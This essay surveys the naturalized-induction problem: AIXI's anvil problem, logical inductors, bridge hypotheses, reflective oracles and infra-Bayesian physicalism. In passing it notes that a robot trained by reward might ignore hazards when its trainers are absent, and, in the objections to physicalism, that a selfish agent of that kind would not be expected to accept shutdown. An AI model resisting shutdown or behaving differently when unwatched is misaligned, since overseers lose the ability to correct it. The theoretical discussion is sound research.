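An agent that can act on the world can also act on itself. A robot that runs a logical inductor could drain its own battery, replace its camera, or crush the computer that calculates the inductor's prices. To predict the effects of these actions, the robot needs a model of the world that includes itself.

Naturalized induction is the problem of building a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it models. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Rob Bensinger (2013) began a series of posts on the problem that drew on arguments by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) tried to state the problem mathematically and listed what was missing.

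A Cartesian reasoner models the world with a fixed boundary between itself and its environment. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that minds and bodies are separate kinds of thing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such a reasoner to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing that happens in the game can change how the player thinks.

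### What Solomonoff's hypotheses leave out

Each hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory is a program that prints a stream of symbols. The program may simulate a whole universe along the way, but the theory uses only what it prints, and it treats each printed symbol as a reading. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, calls this a bridge axiom, a link between model and data that the reasoner can never revise. The theory cannot represent the possibility that the computer making the forecast is the gray box under the table.

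Solomonoff's predictor also can't be contained in any of its own hypotheses, because it is uncomputable and they are programs. Limiting the programs doesn't help. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs shorter than some length, each running for at most t steps between readings. Running them all takes the predictor more than t steps per reading, so any world that contains it needs more than t steps too. No such world is among its hypotheses, so it assigns probability zero to its own existence.

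Solomonoff's problem specifies which environments a predictor might face, how to score its forecasts, and how much weight each environment gets. Soares finds all three unsettled for a reasoner inside its world. The environments should be those that contain the reasoner, but nobody has a good definition of a program containing an algorithm. It isn't clear whether a reasoner should score better for building a new sensor, or for making its surroundings easier to predict. The weights should favor simple realities, which is hard to formalize without knowing what kinds of reality are possible.

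### The anvil

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's method to predict which readings and rewards would follow each possible sequence of actions, then acts to get the highest expected reward. Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. A person knows that dropping an anvil on their own head would end their experiences, but Bensinger argues that AIXI would expect its readings to continue in some form.

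His reason is that the shortest programs for the robot's past readings keep printing after the anvil lands. Suppose the shortest has 1,000 bits, and a rule that stops the printing when the anvil lands takes another 30. The longer program then starts out about a billion times less probable. Both programs fit every reading so far, so the data haven't changed that ratio.

This estimate depends on what the shortest program does. If it only summarizes patterns in the readings, a rule about anvils adds bits to its length. But it might simulate the physics of the room, including the camera, and print the voltage on the camera's cable. An anvil in the simulation would smash the camera, and the program would print zeros from then on without any special rule. One reader of Bensinger's post made the general point that Solomonoff's hypotheses can be models of the entire universe, including states that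 don't contain the agent.

Bensinger wrote the post as a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI. The defender also suggests adding a sensor that scans the robot's own transistors, so that its data would include facts about its hardware. Another suggestion is to train the robot by lowering its reward as it approaches danger. The defender argues that after eight dangerous objects, a predictor as good as Solomonoff's should recognize the ninth. Bensinger answers that this teaches the robot which things its trainers consider dangerous, so it would expect no punishment for a hazard they don't recognize, or for approaching a cliff while they are away.

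A better reply appears in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share their data. It can learn by experiment that destroying a machine ends its data from that place and its ability to act there. If this has happened with nine of ten machines, the simplest rule that fits also covers the tenth, so AIXI should expect to receive no data and be unable to act once the last machine is destroyed.

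This argument seems right about readings. Changes to the robot's thinking are harder to handle, because AIXI's formula assumes that every later action will be the best one given everything observed so far. Suppose a magnet would erase the robot's memory but leave its camera and arm intact. AIXI could treat this as a loss of control, in an environment where its commands stop working and the arm moves as a forgetful robot's would. Its forecasts would then be right if the robot had seen enough similar cases.

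An upgrade is harder to translate this way. Suppose a time-limited version of AIXI could install a chip that would let it search for better plans. It assumes that its present procedure will choose its future actions, so its forecasts never include the better plans. It would value the chip only if its trainers had rewarded similar upgrades.

Thinking can also have physical effects. In a game Soares describes, a box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires an enormous calculation. If the agent's computer gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes. Hutter's environments receive only the agent's actions, but the heat depends on how the agent computes them.

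A reader of Soares's forum post, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, asked whether heat sensors would solve this problem. The sensors would let the agent learn that the prizes disappear after a high temperature reading. But the agent could not infer from its model that thinking less would keep the temperature down, because the amount of thinking isn't one of its actions.

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct repair, in which Solomonoff's mixture predicts the agent's actions and observations as one sequence. Their test case is an environment where each observation repeats the action before it, so the theorems of Lattimore and colleagues on repeated bits apply. The unnormalized mixture can fail to learn this rule for some sequence of actions, but the normalized mixture learns every deterministic computable environment.

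The failure involves actions that an adversary picked, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause it. Even in the successful case, the actions are only more symbols in the data, and the model doesn't represent the machine that produces them. Wyeth and Hutter mention reflective oracles and infra-Bayesian physicalism as more sophisticated or more radical approaches.

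### Requirements for a reasoner inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe what distinguishes an agent inside its environment from a player outside the game. It has no clearly defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it consists of the same kind of parts as everything else. Combining this with the complaints against Solomonoff's predictor gives seven requirements for a naturalized reasoner:

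1. It could exist in a world that it can describe.
2. It has accurate beliefs about its own reasoning.
3. It doesn't need a complete model of the world.
4. Its data are events in the world it models.
5. It can learn which physical sensor its data come from.
6. It can foresee damage to itself, including being switched off.
7. It can be uncertain about which of several copies it is.

A logical inductor with observation atoms meets the requirement about existence, at least in principle. It is computable, so a large enough computer could run it. Suppose the whole world, including that computer and its camera, follows a program W. The time-limited Solomonoff predictor can't consider W because it would have to run W. A logical inductor needs only a sentence about W, such as "for every n, b_n is true exactly when the nth bit from W's camera is 1". If this sentence is true, nothing refutes it, so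 its limiting price is above zero.

The market can even become confident about W. Each instance of the sentence becomes provable once the reading has arrived and there has been time to finish the calculation, so the price of the nth instance on day n tends to $1. The market may still forecast the camera poorly because, as with remote digits of π, it can have the right rule and be unable to compute the next bit in time. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same situation, in which an agent knows the true physics and initial conditions but can infer their consequences only very approximately.

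A logical inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for efficiently computable sequences of sentences, in a theorem called Introspection. If the price of the nth sentence on day n is 43 cents, then for large n the inductor gives a price near $1 to the sentence "today's price of the nth sentence is between 40 and 45 cents". The guarantee excludes prices very close to 40 or 45 cents, for the same reason that Putnam's diagonal stream is hard to forecast.

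However, these beliefs are about a mathematical function. "Today's price" means the number the pricing program outputs when it runs correctly. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the robot's memory, the robot may act on 93 cents while the function's value is still 43 cents. Introspection does not cover the number in memory.

Of these requirements, a logical inductor does best on the one about incomplete models. Each of its traders can use a single regularity, for instance that the picture goes dark when the hall lamp is off. Demski and Garrabrant note that when none of a Bayesian's hypotheses is true of the whole world, its probabilities may oscillate forever, they may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. A logical inductor's prices converge, and they are calibrated in the limited sense that applies to continuous weightings. Its estimates of hidden quantities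 can still be arbitrary, as with the crystal inside the lamp.

### Data from outside the model

A logical inductor doesn't meet the requirement that its data be events in the world it models. Its data come from the deductive process, a list of sentences that is part of the market's definition and is treated as certain. In the theory, physical events can affect prices only through this list. Dust in the robot's fan might slow its computer until one day's prices take a week to calculate, but a day in the theory is a numbered step with no specified length. A designer could give the robot data about the dust by adding a clock reading and a fan speed to the list, but the list itself would still be outside the model.

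The atom b_n is a fresh symbol, and no axiom links it to a physical sensor. If a technician swaps the cables of the door camera and the garage camera overnight, the same atoms now describe a different room. The criterion applies as before, because it refers only to which sentences the list contains. The reasoner has to get the link between atoms and sensors from somewhere else, and a bridge hypothesis is the obvious candidate.

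### Shutdown

The market's own bets give it misleading evidence about shutdown. Let s_n be the sentence "the robot is running on day n", and suppose the robot's log adds s_n to the deductive process each day the robot runs. When the robot is off, the log adds nothing, so a bet on s_n either settles in favor of s_n or never settles.

Suppose robots of this model break down for good on one day in a thousand. A trader who sells a share of s_n every day for 99.9 cents is asking a fair price, but loses a tenth of a cent on each day the robot runs. On the day the robot breaks down, when the trader would have won, the market no longer exists. For an ideal inductor that runs forever, the price of s_n goes to $1, by the argument against lasting bias.

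Knowing about other robots doesn't help much. If the log also records a thousand robots of the same model, the market's prices will come to reflect that about one in a thousand of them fails each day. But traders who bet on this robot's survival have never lost, so the price of its own survival still drifts toward $1. An outsider with the same records would have no reason to treat this robot as special.

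The problem affects only permanent shutdowns. If the robot restarts after ten days and an outside clock shows the gap, the log can record that the robot was off on those days. The bets then settle, and the market can learn how often such gaps occur.

The criterion also doesn't reward survival. It applies to an infinite sequence of price lists, and changing finitely many of them never affects whether the sequence satisfies it. If a robot runs for 500 days and then drops an anvil on itself, its 500 price lists could be the beginning of a logical inductor, whatever they contained.

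### Copies

The LessWrong wiki entry *naturalized induction* lists as part of the problem the case where a reasoner doesn't know which copy of itself it is. Suppose a technician copies a logical inductor into two robots. Their cameras deliver identical readings until day 100, when the first robot will see a red light and the second a green one. Before then, both have run the same program on the same data, so they post the same price for "the light is red". The logical induction criterion doesn't require any particular price, such as 50 cents, because one bet can't earn a trader unlimited gains.

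If the technician repeats the procedure on every robot each night, each copy accumulates its own record of red and green lights. After 1,000 nights, about 99.8% of the copies have seen red between 45% and 55% of the time. If the lights follow no pattern that an efficient trader could use, most copies will eventually price red at close to 50 cents. A few copies will have seen mostly red and will price it much higher.

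Each of these copies satisfies the criterion, which compares a copy's prices only with that copy's own record. To call 50 cents the right price, we have to assume that every copy counts equally. That assumption is about the copies as physical objects, and logical induction doesn't include it.

### Pricing a bridge hypothesis

The simplest way to link a logical inductor's data to the world is to write each bridge hypothesis as an ordinary sentence and let the market price it. Bensinger's toy world makes it possible to test this. A reasoner named Cai sees colors in groups of four, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta:

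CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY.

Cai's theory is that it is the middle tile of a 3-by-3 grid, in which every tile is black, white or gray. The four colors in a group come from the southern, western, northern and eastern tiles, in that order. Here is a bridge hypothesis:

*At every time, and in each of the four directions, Cai sees cyan exactly when the tile there is black, yellow exactly when it is white, and magenta exactly when it is gray.*

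Two observation atoms can encode each color, and a few extra predicates can describe the tiles, so this is a single sentence that a logical inductor can price. It implies nothing about the colors until we add a law for how the tiles change. Bensinger gives two combinations that fit the data:

- **Hypothesis A** uses the bridge above with a complicated law. Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and gray on the other turns black. A black tile with white on both sides turns white, unless a third neighbor is also white.
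- **Hypothesis B** uses a simple law, in which neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes. Its bridge is more complicated, because a gray tile to the north looks cyan.

In both cases the bottom row and the middle tile stay black. We can work out where the gray tiles must be if every gray tile next to a white one turns white and the white neighbors turn gray:

| Time | Colors | Gray tiles under A | Gray tiles under B |
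|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | east | east |
| 2 | CYYY | northeast | northeast |
| 3 | CYCM | east | north, east |
| 4 | CYYY | northeast | northwest, northeast |
| 5 | CYCM under A, CMCM under B | east | west, north, east |

The second color at time 5 separates the two hypotheses. Suppose that beforehand A costs 2 cents, B costs 6 cents, and "the second color will be yellow" costs 50 cents. If the color is yellow, conditioning on it raises A to 4 cents and lowers B to 0. If it is magenta, B rises to 12 cents and A falls to 0.

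### What no color can settle

A yellow reading refutes B as a whole but not its bridge. Under the law in A, the northern tile alternates between white and black after time 2 and never turns gray, so the claim "a gray tile to the north looks cyan" makes no difference to what Cai sees. Combined with the law and starting tiles of A, the claim fits every color that Cai will ever receive. To test it, something would have to put a gray tile to the north. If Cai could do that itself, it would face the problem of forced exploration, since bets on the claim would settle only if Cai tried it.

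No experiment could distinguish some other pairs of hypotheses. Suppose we swap the words "black" and "white" throughout hypothesis A, in the bridge, the law and the starting tiles. The new hypothesis implies the same color readings, so conditioning on readings never changes the ratio of the two hypotheses' prices. This may be harmless if black and white are only labels, but it matters if Cai's designers want it to make more tiles white, because the two hypotheses differ on which tiles are white.

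An independent report about the tiles could settle both questions. If a technician who can see the grid enters "the northern tile is gray at time 6" as an axiom, the color Cai sees shows which bridge hypothesis is right. But Cai must then treat the report as certain. If the technician reports only that an instrument showed gray, Cai needs another bridge hypothesis for the instrument.

When observations don't favor one hypothesis over another, the reasoner's preference depends on its starting prices. Bensinger points out that a prior over bridge hypotheses has to balance two errors. If it gives complicated bridges too much probability, the reasoner can explain any experience by positing a universe made of a single apricot, with a separate bridge for each atom. If it allows only the simplest bridges, the reasoner concludes that the world consists of objects shaped like its own experiences.

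The Occam bounds give logical inductors a weak form of this balance. The lower bound on a hypothesis's price depends on the length of its law, starting tiles and bridge together. If the shortest program that prints A has 70 bits and the one that prints B has 65, the lower bound for B is 32 times higher. But the bounds only limit prices from below, and for any finite list of hypotheses that observations can't separate, a well-funded trader can push the prices almost anywhere above zero.

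### Bridges to the reasoner's own hardware

Bensinger also wants bridge hypotheses that link a reasoner's thoughts to the hardware that runs them. A single black tile is too simple to do Cai's reasoning, so Cai's picture of itself must be wrong or incomplete. He suggests that data about the machine's state, such as its memory use, could help the reasoner learn what it is.

A logical inductor has the advantage that it can check some bridge hypotheses by calculation. Suppose a sensor reads one memory cell, and the hypothesis is "the cell reads 1 on day n exactly when the price of φ on day n is above 50 cents". The reading enters the deductive process, and a long enough calculation proves what the price was, so each instance of the hypothesis settles. The market can then learn whether the link holds, and how often the memory fails if the failures are frequent enough. A bridge to a tile outside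 the machine can't be checked this way, because Cai can't calculate the tile's color independently.

The same method can express a hypothesis about destruction, such as "if the middle tile turns white, Cai sees no more colors". The sentence is consistent with the axioms and with everything Cai has seen, so its limiting price lies strictly between $0 and $1. While Cai exists, a bet on the sentence can be settled only if the middle tile turns white and the colors continue, which would refute it. Cai's designers could push the price close to $1 with a well-funded trader. The price would then be high because the designers chose it, and Cai could rely on the hypothesis without ever having tested it.

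Bensinger objects to removing this uncertainty by adding the bridge as an axiom. The designers are not completely certain how the machine's data arise from the physical world, and making the machine more stubborn can't supply the missing knowledge. The axiom may become false if somebody later replaces the camera. If the machine had a second source of information about the tiles, the axiom could also contradict its observations, which would leave no plausible worlds.

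### The judgment of *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant discuss logical induction in the part of their survey on world-models that fit inside an agent. They are concerned that ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires knowing what every hypothesis implies. If we don't know a hypothesis's consequences, we don't know how much credit it deserves after an observation. They therefore regard logical uncertainty as a problem for empirical reasoning as well as for mathematics.

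They call logical induction "an early attempt" at an analog of Solomonoff induction that includes mathematical uncertainty. Garrabrant was the first author of the 2016 paper that introduced logical induction, so this is partly an assessment of his own work.

The survey lists naturalized induction, the problem of learning world-models that include the reasoner itself, separately from logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant attribute the difficulty to what Caspar Oesterheld called a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". Cai's colors and tiles are an example. A market can price sentences that link colors to tiles, but it has no basis for pricing one above another if the colors would be the same whichever were true.

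## Other theories of a reasoner inside its world

Logical induction lets a reasoner describe a world that contains it, but the reasoner's data still come from outside that world. Two other research programs address different parts of the problem of naturalized induction. One extends Solomonoff's predictor with a reflective oracle, so that its hypotheses can include worlds that contain the predictor. The other, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has the reasoner look for its own program inside each world it considers, instead of relying on bridge hypotheses.

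### Programs that ask about each other

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first player planned to choose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails, and the first would predict that and switch to tails. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

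*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an imaginary device that removes the contradiction. A program can ask the device whether some program T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and T may itself use the device. The device answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with a fresh draw each time. A device that meets these conditions for every question is a reflective oracle, and the paper proves that one exists.

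A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the right answer would be no. If the oracle answered yes 30% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 70%, so the oracle should always answer yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

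The oracle lets an agent be an ordinary part of the world it reasons about. Suppose the world is a program that pays $20 if the agent outputs 0 and $15 if it outputs 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, these payments might be worth 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. The answer is no, so the agent outputs 0 and gets $20. The same procedure works if the world contains other agents that use the oracle.

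In Matching Pennies, two agents that choose this way must each show heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle, so in a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

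The agent needs a model of what each action would cause before it can query the oracle. If it has never pulled the right-hand lever, for example, the oracle doesn't help it learn what reward that lever gives.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Solomonoff's predictor is too hard to compute to appear in its own hypotheses. Giving the hypotheses a conventional oracle, such as a device that solves the halting problem, would not fix this, because the best predictor for them would then need a still stronger device.

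With a reflective oracle, each hypothesis is a program that takes the bits so far, may toss coins and consult the oracle, and outputs the next bit. Some of these programs don't always finish. Suppose one outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. Asked whether the probability of a 1 is above p, the oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5, but it can switch anywhere in between. If it switches at 0.42, a program can find that point by binary search, asking about 1/2, then 1/4, then 3/8, and so on, and then treat the hypothesis as giving a 1 with probability 0.42 and a 0 with probability 0.58.

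Once each hypothesis's probabilities sum to one, a program with the oracle can combine the hypotheses into one reflective predictor, which dominates every hypothesis and is itself one of them. Wyeth and Hutter recount that Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this idea in 2015 to build a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers.

The hypotheses now include worlds that contain the predictor and respond to it. A simple example is the program that generates Putnam's diagonal stream. It queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Because this program is one of the hypotheses, the expected sum of the predictor's squared errors on its stream is bounded. Any forecast other than exactly 50% is wrong by more than 50 percentage points, so with probability 1 the predictor makes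 only finitely many such forecasts. Eventually, then, every forecast is exactly 50%, and the bits behave more and more like fair coin tosses. By contrast, a logical inductor's price on its own diagonal stream comes very close to 50 cents but may never reach it.

Like P_∞ and unlike M, the reflective predictor gives the completions of Peano arithmetic a positive probability, assuming arithmetic is consistent. This is because it dominates a program that prints such a completion. The program goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order, keeping either the sentence or its negation. To choose, it queries the oracle about a search that outputs 0 if it refutes the sentence from what the program has kept so far, and 1 if it refutes the negation. If one of them is refutable, the oracle has to select the other. If neither is, both choices are consistent.

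In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage k, it considers ways of answering the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^−k, and runs the programs those questions are about for k steps to check that the answers are consistent. It then looks for more precise answers that extend the ones that passed. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, and at least one can be extended forever, so the search can settle on an answer to each question, although nobody can compute when.

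A reflective oracle therefore can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answers, including its answer to a question about the program itself. The program could then do the opposite with certainty, which is the contradiction that the random answers prevent.

### Several predictors in one world

A Bayesian agent learns to predict other agents if its prior gives their actual behavior a positive probability. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until day t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any belief over these policies is another policy on the list, so two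 such players have a grain of truth. If we add "copy the other player's last move", the best response may no longer be on the list.

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define a class of policies that includes every computable one and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that every computable game has limit-computable strategies with a grain of truth, and that some of these converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know the game.

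A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good decisions in an unknown environment. An agent may avoid actions that would correct its prior because it fears they would cause irreversible harm. Leike and his co-authors address this problem with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. If every agent does this, their play converges to an approximate equilibrium.

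### Learning from incomplete models, with a bound

Kusum, in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that the reflective predictor can learn from incomplete models. Suppose a model gives a lowest and a highest allowed probability for a 1 after each history. For a noisy sensor like the one in Kosoy's example, the limits might be 10% and 90%. Let d_t be the distance from the forecast on day t to the allowed range. If the true distribution stays within the range, then

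Σ E[d_t²] ≤ ½ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C is a constant that depends on the predictor. If K + C is 200, the sum is at most 69.3. The expected number of days on which the forecast lies more than 10 percentage points outside the range is then at most about 6,900.

The proof builds a copy of the predictor that makes the same forecasts, except that it moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest allowed value. A program with the oracle can compute this copy, so it is one of the hypotheses, and the predictor can't do worse than the copy by more than a fixed amount. Each forecast outside the range gives the copy an expected advantage, and these advantages must have a finite sum because of that bound.

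This argument doesn't work for Solomonoff's M, because M's forecasts are too hard to compute, so a patched copy of M need not be among its hypotheses. M_norm does learn deterministic rules, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for it grows exponentially with the length of the rule, while the bound here grows in proportion to the length.

Kusum's argument for unbiased forecasts resembles the one for logical inductors, with hypotheses in place of traders. At a price of 60 cents, the trader in the coin example multiplied its wealth by 1.04 after each head and by 0.94 after each tail. The matching hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.6 · 1.04 = 62.4% and tails a probability of 0.4 · 0.94 = 37.6%. Divide the probability this hypothesis gives the flips so far by the probability the predictor gives them, and the ratio changes after each flip by the same factor as the trader's wealth. Domination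 limits this ratio just as the logical induction criterion limits the trader's wealth. The average difference between bit and forecast therefore tends to zero on every stream, even when the average is weighted by a continuous function of the forecast.

Kusum notes that for sentences that settle late, the corresponding theorem about logical inductors shows only that the average error repeatedly returns close to zero. Late settlement doesn't arise for a predictor of bits.

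Another theorem constructs a version of the reflective predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis. After each of the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on, its forecast for the next bit encodes one probability from one hypothesis, scaled to lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Any stream starts with at most one of these strings, so the encoding lowers the probability of the data by at most a factor of three.

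### Limits of the oracle approach

Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Because some reflective oracle is limit computable, a randomized anytime algorithm can approximate the agent, a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. In their view, the reflective version's serious limitation is that it still models an agent with unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how that agent would treat its own improvement.

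The reflective predictor's thinking takes no time, so it has no logical uncertainty about computable facts and can't represent Soares's box, where the outcome depends on how hot the agent's computer gets. Demski and Garrabrant credit reflective oracles with treating agents like any other part of the environment, but they too find that agents built this way have major limitations.

The oracle doesn't remove the need for a bridge either, because nothing in the theory identifies the copy of the predictor's code in a modeled world as the one receiving the bits.

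Wyeth and Hutter also found that when Solomonoff's mixture predicts the agent's actions along with its observations, the agent treats its actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses a button 90% of the time and the button gives a reward. Under the second, the agent presses it 10% of the time and the button gives no reward. When this agent considers pressing, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%, although pressing doesn't change whether the button gives a reward. AIXI itself would keep the weight at 50%.

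*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) combines prediction of a whole universe with the reflective approach. Its agents use a mixture over universes, some of which contain agents that use the same mixture. They consult the mixture through an oracle, which must answer questions about a system that includes the oracle itself. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for a mixture with Solomonoff's weights, so this kind of mixture is possible.

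### Hypotheses about physics and programs together

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that bridge hypotheses distort a reasoner's sense of what is simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. The hypothesis "physics changes when all my pixels go black" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics when written in terms of the camera's readings. Written in terms of physics, it would have to describe that particular camera, which would make it much longer and so far less probable. They add that a Cartesian reasoner takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution.

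In their theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of programs together. Each hypothesis can describe the physical world in its own terms, such as tiles, atoms or quantum fields. The computational part assigns an output to every program on a list. An agent can therefore be uncertain about a program's output in the same way that it is uncertain about the weather.

In this theory, a belief is a set of probability distributions, as in Kosoy's incomplete models. The agent judges each plan by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. The theory must define what it means for a physical world to run a program before it can determine whether a world contains the agent.

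### The bridge transform

The bridge transform determines which programs a hypothetical world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, the agent has no idea which, and the physical world consists of a lamp:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 1 | 90% | 10% |
| If the output is 0 | 30% | 70% |
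| Shared by both rows | 30% | 10% |

The transform sorts the possible cases into those where the lamp reveals the output and those where it doesn't. A case belongs to the second group only if we can swap the output and still have probabilities that the hypothesis allows. If the output is 1, the lamp is on with probability 90%, but at most 30% can belong to the second group, because the lamp is on only 30% of the time if the output is 0. Cases with the lamp off can add at most 10%, because the lamp is off only 10% of the time if the output is 1. The second group therefore has probability at most 40%, so the world runs the program with probability at least 60%.

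It is as if a computer ran the program and displayed the result on the lamp 60% of the time, and the rest of the time the lamp's state did not depend on the program. If the two rows were identical, the hypothesis would not require the program to run. If the lamp were always on for 1 and always off for 0, the program would certainly be running.

The 60% is only a lower bound, because a more detailed description of the lamp could show that its wiring runs the program without affecting whether the lamp is on.

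### Why one probability distribution is not enough

When a reader asked whether ordinary probabilities would be enough, Kosoy replied that the bridge transform would then treat more or less every program as running. To see this, suppose instead that the lamp ignores the program and the agent gives the output 1 a probability of exactly 50%.

Suppose the output is 1 and the lamp gives no information about it. Changing the output to 0 should be allowed, but it would raise the probability of 0 above 50%, which contradicts the hypothesis. No case can pass the test, so the transform implies that the program is certainly running, although the lamp is unrelated to the program. If the hypothesis leaves the probability of each output completely open, the change is allowed, and the transform correctly gives no evidence that the program runs.

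Kosoy's more general reason is the one behind incomplete models, that an agent smaller than the universe can't have a complete description of it.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent's decision procedure is a program that takes the history of observations and actions as input and outputs an action. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Filan how this replaces a bridge hypothesis. To check whether a world would show it a red room, the agent asks whether that world would look different if the agent's program responded to a red room by raising the left hand instead of the right. If so, the world runs the program with a red room as input, so the agent can expect to see one.

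This test would rule out Cai's theory that it is the middle tile of a small grid. A single black tile can't run Cai's reasoning, so nothing in the grid would depend on how Cai's program responds to cyan. The agent can more or less ignore worlds that don't contain it. It can also represent its own destruction as a world that runs its program on the history up to day 500 but not on any longer history.

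The theory doesn't count copies. Kosoy argues that no clear line separates two copies from one. Two servers running the same program in different rooms might seem to be two copies, but so might a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. If a technician's two robots are about to see different lights, the hypothesis can be that the world will run the program on both inputs. The theory doesn't give each robot a 50% probability of seeing red.

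Kosoy and Appel also restrict the actions for which the agent takes responsibility. If someone simulates the agent with false memories, the agent doesn't count the simulation's actions as its own choices. Without this rule, it could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn. It applies a similar rule to the computer it uses for calculations, taking responsibility only where the computer's results are correct.

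### Objections to physicalism

The most serious objection, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge, is that the theory doesn't allow an agent to prefer that the world run fewer programs. If the agent disliked the program in the lamp example, its worst case would always be that the program was running, because the transform can never rule this out. Kosoy and Appel call this constraint the monotonicity principle.

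It follows that destroying everything is always the worst outcome, and that creating another, disconnected world never makes things worse. Death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and Kosoy and Appel note that this is a reason not to expect such an agent to accept being shut down. People don't reason this way, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel offer several responses. They prefer the view that humans aren't perfect physicalists, so the theory may need an extension for agents that are Cartesian but live in a physical world. Another response is that something is wrong with the formalism, although the simple fix they considered breaks the connection between coarse and detailed descriptions of the same world. A third is that an agent can never be certain that death ends its experiences, and a fourth is that we should accept the strange consequences.

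A second objection is that which programs a world runs seems to depend on what the agent believes. Suppose one hypothesis says the lamp is on exactly when the program's output is 1, and another says it is on exactly when the output is 0. Each hypothesis implies that the world runs the program. In an even mixture of the two, the lamp is on 50% of the time whatever the output, so the evidence that the program runs disappears. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by applying the transform to each hypothesis before mixing. They leave open whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world runs.

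The theory also has fewer proven results than competing theories. Kosoy told Filan that the article proves no bounds on the agent's losses. She expects simple ones to hold, for example that an agent that can easily identify its world by experiment would do as well as if it had known the answer from the start. The published definitions cover only finite sets of states and programs. About a year after the article, she wrote that she had made little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new ones, and that the theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction.

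Physicalism isn't redundant even though Solomonoff's predictor is universal. Kosoy and Appel point out that a physicalist prior, translated into ordinary hypotheses about readings, has to include the agent's source code. If that code were a million bits long, Solomonoff's error bound would allow his predictor a total logarithmic loss of about 693,000 nats before it matched the physicalist one.

The following table compares the two theories with a logical inductor that receives observations as axioms.

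| | Logical induction with observations | Solomonoff's predictor with a reflective oracle | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is computable | Daily prices, very slowly; limiting forecasts only in the limit | Forecasts, given the oracle; the oracle only in the limit | Depends on the prior; not computable with a prior like Solomonoff's |
| How data enter | As axioms in a list outside the modeled world | As a string of bits from outside the modeled world | As inputs on which the modeled world runs the agent's program |
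| Whether mathematical facts can be uncertain | Yes, with prices that learn patterns and frequencies | Not if a program can settle them | Yes, as sets of distributions over program outputs |
| What is guaranteed about self-reference | Prices for statements about its own prices become accurate, except very close to a threshold | Bounded expected error in worlds that contain the predictor and use the same oracle | The agent can identify worlds that run its program, but no bounds on learning or loss |
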